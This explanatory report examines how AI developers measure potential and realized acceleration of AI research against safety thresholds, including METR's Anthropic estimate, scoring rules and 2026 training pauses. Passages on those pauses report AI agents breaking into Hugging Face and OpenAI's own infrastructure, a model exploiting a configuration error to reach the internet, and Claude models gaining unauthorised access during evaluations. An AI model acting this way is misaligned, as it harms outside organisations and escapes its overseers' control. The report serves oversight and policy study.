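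Some of these faults are easy to fix. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and reporting how long each had used the model. It also recommends either letting respondents enter any percentage or adding an option such as "less than 1%". Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question from its productivity survey and say how long people had spent answering. Better surveys would reduce the noise, but they would still measure opinions about a model's potential, and checking those opinions would require records of actual use.

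### From tasks to a whole organisation

Even accurate values of *f* and *s* for individual tasks would not be enough to determine how much faster an organisation could work. An agent in a test usually has its own computing budget, while thousands of agents in a laboratory would compete for the same chips. People can also limit the pace. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and a test that ends when the agent submits its code leaves out that review time. The company also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

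An organisation can respond to bottlenecks by automating some of the review, or by choosing its experiments more carefully so that they need less computing power. Testers can therefore underestimate a model's potential if they assume that today's bottlenecks will stay the same, or overestimate it if they ignore the bottlenecks.

### How large a margin

If tests can understate a model's abilities, a developer could allow for this by acting before its estimate reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and a model can do 90% of a laboratory's research work ten times as fast as the staff. This would almost exactly double the pace, according to the formula for the invented laboratory and Redwood Research's conversion from staff speed to AI progress. If the testers underestimated the model's speed by a factor of 2.2, the difference between the two scaffolds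 on Anthropic's kernel task, and perhaps also overlooked some of the work it can do, their estimate would fall below the threshold.

| What the developer measures | Share of the work | Speed compared with people | Estimated pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's true ability | 90% | 10 times | 2.0 times the baseline |
| The result with weaker tools | 90% | 4.4 times | 1.6 times the baseline |
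| The result with weaker tools and some work overlooked | 85% | 4.4 times | 1.5 times the baseline |

On these assumptions, the developer would have to act when the estimated acceleration reaches about 1.5 or 1.6 to catch a true doubling. This margin of 20 to 25% is smaller than the error in the model's speed, which is more than a factor of two, because the work left to people and the limits on computing power dampen the error's effect.

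Tests can overstate potential acceleration by just as much. If a developer concludes from tidy tasks that the model can do 90% of the work, but poor judgement limits it to 75%, the estimate is 2.0 when the true figure is about 1.6. A margin would then make a false alarm even more likely. That risk seems well worth accepting if the alarm triggers an outside review or better record-keeping, which do relatively little harm if premature, but it is harder to justify if the alarm halts development.

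These figures illustrate the calculation and are not a recommended standard. The factor of 2.2 comes from one model on one task, and nobody knows whether it is typical of research work. The conversion to AI progress is even less certain. If Anthropic's fortyfold figure is used instead of Redwood's conversion, the model in the example is far from the threshold, and a 25% margin makes no practical difference.

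The errors also have no common scale. A better scaffold changes the speed of a kernel, the treatment of cheating changes a time horizon by a factor of more than 20, and a conversation changes a survey answer from one category to another. No accepted method converts any of these into a change in the pace of AI progress. To set a margin from experience, developers would need many cases in which they estimated a model's potential and later learned how large it had been. They have few, because the next model usually arrives before anyone has fully used the last one. Some developers also may not look very hard for errors whose correction would trigger their own safeguards sooner.

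Frameworks that allow for later improvements tend not to specify the size of the allowance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one whose developer refers to a "safety buffer" and plans to test more often, or adjust its alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The assessment gave the framework 25% on this criterion because the developer did not make clear which improvements the buffer covered or what forecasts supported its size. A developer could begin to provide this evidence by retesting an older model with the best current tools and publishing the difference in results. This would at least show how much weak elicitation had lowered its earlier estimates, though not how much faster the model could have made its research.

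## Measuring realized acceleration

Once its staff are using a model, a developer can measure how much AI they use, how much more work they finish and how fast its models improve. These measures can give very different results. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the value of Claude's internal use, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. From July to September, each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

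Only the last figure is about the pace of AI progress, which most acceleration thresholds refer to. OpenAI's High level is a partial exception, because it compares a model's impact to that of a capable assistant, and extra output is fairly direct evidence of that impact.

### How much the laboratories use AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. This figure measures how long agents run. A researcher who keeps five agents running for five hours adds 25 agent-hours, or about 3.1 agent-workdays, even if they produce nothing useful. The paper counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the figure covers most, but not all, of their use of coding agents.

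The median researcher's daily use was above $600 by mid-August, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Willison (2026) describes the company's chart of this figure: it stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 in June and then climbs steeply to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase could come from a higher price per token rather than more work given to the model.

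OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the tokens. Token share doesn't measure how much the agents influenced planning, because a decision to drop a project takes a few words and can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

Anthropic tries to measure AI's share of the work directly with its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) explains the two levels that matter most at present. AI "collaborates" when it does large chunks of a task under close human direction, and it "leads" when it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than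 1% in February, and collaborated or led in more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

In the formula for the invented laboratory, these shares are closer to *af*, the fraction of all the work that the model takes over, than to adoption (*a*), the fraction of the work it can do that people give it. The index does not show whether Claude's share grew because newer models could do more, because the staff trusted them with more, or both.

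The index also does not measure how much time Claude saves. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the laboratory would be only 1.35 times as fast. The collaborative work adds to that speedup by an unknown amount, since a researcher who directs Claude closely might finish in a tenth of the time or save almost nothing.

Both companies compile and publish their own figures. Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), so it may miss work that leaves few written records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index is therefore better evidence of a trend within Anthropic than of how Anthropic compares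 with OpenAI.

Heavy use can also create work. In an October study of its own workforce, Anthropic found that in March its agents had worked more hours than its staff for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) explains that these hours are time spent on computation and tool use, not proven useful work. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

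Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports from the same study that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for people. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. A waiting agent costs the laboratory little, but the growing supervision takes time from the people whose work limits overall speed.

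For reasons like these, Chan, Padarath and colleagues measure the extent of automation separately from its effect on progress, and recommend reading several measures together. Use is still worth recording, because AI is unlikely to have caused a sudden acceleration if use is low, but could have if use is high.

### How much more work gets done

Finished work is better evidence of progress than running time, but it is still an indirect measure. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its available computing power had also grown significantly, which may explain some of the increase.

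A drop in requests for help is a less obvious sign of acceleration. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels have declined, and a team that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments no longer does. Agents seem to have taken over some of this troubleshooting, which saves time for both the people who asked for help and those who gave it.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at real tasks from its researchers. Success rates generally rose between January and July, though people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The classifier left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The outcome of much research stays uncertain for weeks or months, so these success rates probably describe the work that is easier to judge.

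Code is the easiest output to count. In June, Anthropic reported that code per engineer was eight times its earlier level, and in its filing it now reports more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the two figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a few months, but nobody has suggested that research at Anthropic sped up that much.

The discussion of a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but gives his own opinion there, contains a simple argument for why code can grow so much faster than research. If every result takes a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, the limit on the invented laboratory's speed applies to code as well as to results. Even instantaneous programming can then only double both if programming takes up half of the researchers' time.

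An eightfold rise in code would therefore be possible only if programming had taken up at least seven eighths of researchers' time, and a 45-fold rise would require about 98%. Since researchers also read, plan, discuss and wait for experiments, it is more likely that they now produce much more code per result. They may test ideas that they would once have skipped or build tools that save a few minutes, and Claude's code may also be longer than theirs. Some of the extra code is surely useful, but we can't determine how much from its volume.

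Studies of software development find similar gains in activity. He et al. (July 2026) found that code contributions reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured releases, and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. A release doesn't measure the value of the work, but it does mean that someone considered the work ready to publish. A laboratory could make a similar comparison by counting how many of its extra experiments lead to a change in one of its main models.

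Developers can also ask their staff how much more productive AI makes them. In informal Slack polls and interviews in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

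People may misjudge even their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is now out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* presents newer data on how AI accelerates software developers. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-estimates, because the developers got the direction of the effect wrong on work they had just done.

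### A rule for the pace of progress

The pace of progress needs a definition that people can apply to actual scores. Anterola and colleagues offer one in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, using an index such as the ECI. They first fit a baseline trend to a company's scores over a fixed past period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. They then take the company's latest frontier model, meaning one that scores higher than all its earlier models, and compare it with a predecessor:

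pace = (score of the new model − score of the earlier model) / years between their releases

The earlier model is normally the previous frontier model. If that came out less than three months before, the rule goes back to the most recent one that is at least three months older. A company crosses the threshold if

pace / baseline pace ≥ 5

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level. Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that the leading companies had already implicitly accepted, and they consider OpenAI's fivefold pace for several months harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling. If "several months" means three, the two conditions bring the same amount of extra progress. Three months at five times the old pace bring 15 months' worth of progress and a year at twice the old pace brings 24, so each brings 12 months' worth more than usual.

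Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the ECI when the company published its system card on 7 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they went back to Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and was 134 days older. The pace was therefore

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

For the baseline, they used Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 and came out 357 days later:

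(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, well short of five but above two.

### How much depends on four scores

The result depends on only four models, two for the recent pace and two for the baseline. The scores are slightly imprecise because Anterola and colleagues read them off a chart in the system card. An error of one point in each score could move the ratio to between about 2.1 and 3.4, which is still above a threshold of two and below a threshold of five.

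The choice of models matters more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, so the same four scores and Opus 4.6's score of 152 also give the pace over other periods.

| Models compared | Days between them | Points a year | Ratio to the baseline of 16.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 273 | 9.4 | 0.57 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
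| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 407 | 20.6 | 1.26 |

Anthropic's scores had risen unusually slowly in the nine months before Opus 4.5, so part of the 2.66 ratio may be a return to trend. Over the whole period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the pace was only about a quarter above the baseline. But if those nine months were used as the baseline, the ratio would be about 4.7, close to the threshold of five. Anyone who could choose the period after seeing the scores could support almost any conclusion, which is a good argument for fixing the baseline in advance, as Anterola and colleagues do.

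The ratio also depends on how the models are dated. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the day each model became available inside the company, but they often have to use the release date. If Mythos Preview had been ready a month before its release and Opus 4.5 had been released as soon as it was finished, the interval would shrink to 103 days and the ratio would rise to about 3.5.

These problems come from the small number of models. A company releases only a few frontier models a year, so one especially good model can dominate the result. More benchmarks would not remove these problems, since earlier work that Anterola and colleagues cite found the index's slope to be fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks.

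### Why a ratio above two was not a crossing

Since earlier that month, Anthropic's policy had required only a doubling, but the company did not consider the threshold met. One reason is that the policy also requires automation to be a plausible cause of the doubling.

Anthropic had observed a fourfold productivity gain but thought a doubling would take a fortyfold gain, so on its own figures AI assistance could not have caused most of the jump in scores. Mythos Preview could not have caused it either, because the work that produced the jump had to happen before the model was finished.

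The jump also took only 134 days. Mythos Preview scored 16 points above Opus 4.5, while the baseline pace would have brought about 6 points in that time. The extra 10 points are roughly 60% of the extra progress that a full year at twice the baseline pace would bring. A company could reasonably wait to see whether the pace lasted, but waiting for a full year of evidence would go against the wording of the clause, which also covers expected acceleration.

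A jump in one model's scores can have causes other than acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that a recent jump on agentic tasks was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers could not sustain. This was a sensible explanation for one strong model, but checking it required internal data on training runs, which METR examined later in the year.

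Anthropic's position in April depended heavily on the fortyfold estimate, which later evidence makes harder to defend. Anterola and colleagues also argue that the cause of faster progress matters less because it brings biological and cyber risks sooner whether it comes from AI or extra chips. For those risks, the ratio itself is the relevant number, and a test of AI's contribution could delay safeguards that are already needed.

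### What newer models add

METR's assessment includes newer models and uses far more evidence than the example. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

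This baseline includes the slow stretch of 2025. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae reports. From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5, the scores in the example rose by about 13 points a year. If METR's baseline was close to that, the recent pace is about 25 points a year, or only 1.5 times the baseline that Anterola and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because METR fitted a trend to many more scores and Anthropic may have revised its index since April. But it suggests that the newer models' pace would still be far from five times the baseline, and perhaps less than double.

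Estimates also rose through the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz lists estimates of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace from the Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 times from the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9 times from METR. Infobae attributes the last increase to METR's use of newer, unreleased models. Those models make it much less convincing that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue this from the public models alone.

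METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices made in the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for this difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its older models' capabilities, in which case part of the measured acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

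The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR thinks it may exaggerate the real improvement. Research on vaguer questions could be speeding up much less. Allowing for all this, METR concludes that the true figure for well-specified tasks is probably around 2, but would not be surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. METR had such evidence. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which makes Todd's explanation unlikely for the trend as a whole. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about this. It also thought other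 factors had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, which supports Anthropic's reluctance in April to attribute the jump to AI.

The 80% makes a difference to the comparison with a threshold. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would then be about 1.18, perhaps because of more staff or better ideas. Compared with that pace, realized acceleration is

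1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

Anthropic's policy requires at least twice the pace without AI, which would be about 2.36 times the old pace. The observed 1.9 falls clearly short. But at the top of METR's confidence interval, the pace is 2.8, and the same 80% implies a pace without AI of 1.36. That ratio is just over 2, which would be enough if progress without AI had never been faster over an extended period. METR's evidence therefore does not settle whether Anthropic has observed the required doubling.

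The estimate suggests Anthropic's fortyfold figure was too high. Staff reported a twelvefold gain at most, and METR's doubts about the polls suggest the true gain was smaller. Yet AI assistance seems to have raised the pace by about 60%. Under Redwood Research's conversion, an increase of that size requires staff to work only a little over three times as fast. The benchmarks may overstate progress, but probably not by enough to make a fortyfold gain necessary for a doubling.

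METR and Anthropic did not fully agree, even with access to the same internal data. Anthropic had not declared its threshold met in August. In its review of that month's Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

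## Why observed acceleration comes late

METR published its estimate of a 1.9-fold pace of progress at Anthropic in November 2026, thirteen months after the faster period began. Interviews and analysis took some of that time, but a longer delay comes before analysis can begin, because a model affects the pace of progress only after people have started using it, finished research with it and put the results into a better model.

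### From a finished model to a visible trend

A developer may first hold a new model back from its own researchers, as Anthropic now does for 14 days.

Adoption then takes weeks or months. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in February 2025, but a year later the median researcher at OpenAI was still spending almost nothing on agents. Slow habits are only part of the reason, because the early agents were much weaker. Spending rose steeply after July 2026. If Willison is right that this rise came from access to Astra, it suggests that adoption can also be quick once a clearly better model arrives.

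Staff also have to reorganise their work around the model. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. A laboratory might therefore have to change how it reviews code or shares out chips before faster programming speeds up its research.

The results then have to get into a new model. OpenAI describes a chain in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and add what works to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. Even if an agent helps test an idea in a day, the idea doesn't raise the company's scores until a core run includes it, and the longest runs take three months or more.

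Finally, the change has to stand out from the ordinary scatter of scores. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the old pace was about 16 points a year, so doubling it adds only about 1.4 points a month. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 5 points below the old trend, and Claude Mythos Preview about 5 points above it. A doubled pace takes nearly four months to produce a 5-point lead over that trend and more than seven to produce a 10-point lead. Before then, the doubling is hard to distinguish from one unusually good model.

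These stages overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations. Researchers start using a model when its successor is already in preparation, and one training run can include results from many months of work.

### A new model's score reflects help from older models

Comparing successive models adds its own delay, because a new model's score depends on research that people did before they had the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that its threshold is "backward-looking" for this reason.

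Mythos Preview scored 16 points above Opus 4.5. The people who achieved that gain could use Opus 4.5 and, for roughly the last two months, Opus 4.6, but not Mythos Preview itself. Any help from Mythos Preview first appears in a later model's score, and only in part, because researchers had probably done some of the work for that model before Mythos Preview was ready.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months. It can't measure how much January's model helped its research until it scores the model finished in May. By then the staff are moving to the May model, whose effect on research nobody has measured yet, so the measured pace of research is always about one generation out of date.

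Anterola and colleagues call their threshold conservative because they expect the pace to rise further once the newest model can help. A further rise is likely but not certain, since the newest model may be too expensive for wide use, or the next improvements may be harder to find. The threshold is conservative in the sense that it is unlikely to raise a false alarm. But it relies on a measure that comes a model generation late, so it is not cautious for someone who worries more about missing a real acceleration.

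### The invented laboratory, month by month

Suppose the staff of the invented laboratory at first give its model 30% of the work it can do, then add ten percentage points each month. The table uses the earlier formula, again on the assumption that progress speeds up in proportion to research work.

| Month | Adoption | Speed compared with no AI | Average of the latest three monthly figures |
|---|---|---|---|
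| 0 | 30% | 1.19 | – |
| 2 | 50% | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 70% | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 90% | 1.95 | 1.77 |
| 7 | 100% | 2.17 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 100% | 2.17 | 2.10 |

The speed passes 2 between months 6 and 7, and its three-month average passes 2 at about month 8. The company finds out then if it can measure its own speed directly each month. If it has to score a successor and interpret the score, and this takes another four months, it finds out in month 12. The potential was 2.17 from month 0, and the model never changed.

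A good test in month 0 could have found this potential, but the flawed test described earlier gave 1.67 for the same model. A developer that relied on that result without a safety margin would also have waited for the observed speed.

The early months are a poor guide to the later ones. Raising adoption from 30% to 40% adds only 0.08 to the speed, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.23, because the last tasks handed to the model make up a large part of the work that still takes people's time. Someone who drew a straight line through the first three months would predict a speed of about 1.8 for month 7 and conclude that the laboratory would stay below the threshold.

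### What the pauses of 2026 changed

In the example, adoption rises steadily because the staff decide to use the model more, but a company can also decide to stop. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the resulting restrictions as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

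Much of the work OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

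A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

| What OpenAI paused in 2026 | When the pause began | When work resumed |
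|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | July | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Summer | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Summer | Still paused on 1 September |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security standard | 7 August | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October |

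Anthropic also paused some training and evaluation after security incidents that year. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic had disclosed in July that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

These pauses did not remove any ability from the models, so realized acceleration could fall and recover while potential acceleration stayed the same.

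A short pause can change whether a company appears to have crossed a threshold. Suppose the invented laboratory has reached full adoption and then bans the model for two weeks, during which its speed falls from 2.17 to 1. Its average over the three months that include the ban is 1.99, just below the threshold of 2. The laboratory did make less progress in those months, but relaxing the safeguards would be a mistake because its speed returns to 2.17 on the day the ban ends.

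A pause on one model may also slow a laboratory less than it seems. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%. Help Net Security concludes that restricting one model may move computing power to other research instead of slowing AI development overall. But the figures cover only one week and one kind of work, and experiments on weaker models may be worth less.

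Spending on coding agents rose steeply in the same weeks. OpenAI's researchers were apparently giving agents much more work while the company held back some of its most important training. An observer would have seen a large increase or a decline depending on whether they looked only at agent use or only at reinforcement learning.

### Whether gradual adoption makes the delay harmless

One argument for waiting for observed acceleration is that slow adoption means slow acceleration, so little can go wrong while the effect is small, and safeguards can grow with it.

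This argument is fairly good for the invented laboratory's first few months. Over the first four, the laboratory makes about 5.5 months' worth of progress at the old pace, only a month and a half more than it would have made without AI. By month 8, when the three-month average passes 2, it has made about 13 months' worth. By month 12, when the slower process of scoring and deciding ends and the company learns that it has crossed the threshold, the laboratory has made about 22 months' worth, almost ten more than it would have made without AI.

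Sudden adoption is easier to detect. If the staff gave the model all the work it could do from the first day, the average speed over the first three months would already be 2.17 times the baseline. The laboratory would have gained only three and a half extra months of progress by then, compared with more than five when adoption is gradual, but it would have had only three months to prepare. Whether the warning comes early enough therefore depends on how long the safeguards take to build.

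OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how long it takes to put safeguards in place. Its largest planned run restarted 39 days after the July shutdown, once the company had introduced new safety and security requirements. Midway through that period, OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said that it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web. The September incident showed that the new protections still had gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes a stricter approach with offline environments, which the company tested by having its strongest models try to break out. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed.

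The work took a little over ten weeks, from the first shutdown to the October restart. OpenAI treated it as an emergency and stopped some of its research to do it, so a company that acted less urgently might need longer. Protection against leading states, which Anthropic recommends at its AI R&D threshold, would presumably take longer still.

If the hypothetical laboratory starts a ten-week safeguards project in month 0, it finishes while research is still moving at about 1.4 times the old pace. If it starts in month 8 and doesn't stop the research, it makes more than five months of progress, measured at the old pace, before the safeguards are ready. Safeguards that take six months are barely ready in time even if work starts in month 0, because research passes twice the old pace soon after they are finished. If work starts in month 8, they won't be ready until month 14.

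A finding about ability can lead to much quicker action. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the company had evaluated Astra over the past few days and concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. OpenAI immediately tightened its restrictions on Astra. This is a favourable example because a working attack on a computer system is clear evidence of cyber ability, whereas no test shows as directly that a model would double the pace of research.

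Tests of ability can also fail to give early warning. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If the company had also underestimated the model's ability to do research, a threshold based on potential acceleration would have been triggered too late.

Early safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and it reports that its security work in general has been very costly and caused delays. A company that bears this burden for a year before research speeds up has reason to complain. But much of the preparation, such as designing a monitoring system and testing it on a small scale, costs less than running the system everywhere. A developer could prepare when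 it finds the potential for acceleration and delay full deployment until adoption rises.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

How much a late response matters also depends on whether the pace keeps rising after it doubles. If the pace stays at twice the baseline, each month of delay adds one extra month of progress. If each improvement in the models makes the next one come sooner, each month of delay adds more than the last.

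Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs. They combine three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when models improve, and how much models improve when algorithms do. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

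The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, assuming that both have roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between computing power and ECI scores. It implies that algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. With a return of 1, research effort must also grow by 15% for the next point to come as quickly as the last. If the better model by itself increases research effort by more than 15%, each point comes sooner than the one before.

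Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

The actual effect so far seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Cunningham and colleagues compare this 16-point rise with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff later reported for Mythos Preview, which works out to about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true effect smaller still. On these numbers, the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, and a late response has roughly the same consequences as in the invented laboratory.

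The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is correct and all else is equal, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grows ninefold a year, the required gain rises to about 30%. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

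An acceleration could also fade by itself. AI may speed up one part of model development until another part limits progress, or until little is left to improve. For instance, if a program already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts. The best reason to wait before taking a step as drastic as halting development is that a few fast months might be only a spurt.

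The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. In Anthropic's October polls, staff reported about twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling works out to about 15% per point if the newer model scored five points higher, which is enough to meet the condition, but only about 7% per point if it scored ten points higher. The polls are weak evidence, and staff productivity is only one part of research effort. To get a better estimate, a developer would have to measure how much more research people complete with each new model, which it can do only after people have used the model for some time.

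## What outsiders can verify under each kind of trigger

Only a developer can measure how much more research its staff complete with each new model. It has a stake in the result, because if it finds that it has crossed its threshold, it may have to pay for better security or slow down its most valuable work. Outsiders can correct for this bias only if they can see the evidence themselves. They need the model to test its ability, the developer's internal records to measure its use, and little more than published scores to measure the pace of progress, at least while the developer releases its best models.

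Outsiders can't verify much from a threshold's published wording alone. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who tried to apply OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold after the attack on Hugging Face in July. They thought the models had probably reached Critical. But one of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, acknowledged that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used in the attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer the question. Research inside a company could double in speed without anyone outside noticing, whereas a cyberattack at least has a victim who can report it.

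### Repeating a test of ability

To check a claim about a model's ability, an outsider needs the version the developer's own staff use, with the internal tools and a large computing budget. Anyone can test a released model, but the company's best model for research may be unreleased.

METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can sometimes test models before release if the developer agrees. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. The companies can still influence how long and how thoroughly METR tests because they control that access.

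Even a tester with access has to rely partly on the developer's word. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered the questions on what METR calls an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Specific questions are useful because a company that wants to mislead has to give a false answer, which is riskier than leaving something out.

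The simplest way for a developer to understate a model's ability is to test it with few tokens and basic tools and stop once it falls short. But as Chan, Padarath and colleagues note, companies with strong results will probably publish them for marketing and recruitment. A company that advertises its model as an excellent researcher can't easily call it a poor one in its safety documents, so outsiders should compare those documents with its marketing.

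An outside test is better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at ruling it out. If METR gets a model to do all the work of a research team, the model has that ability, whatever the developer reported. But if METR fails, the developer's staff might still succeed with better tools and more time.

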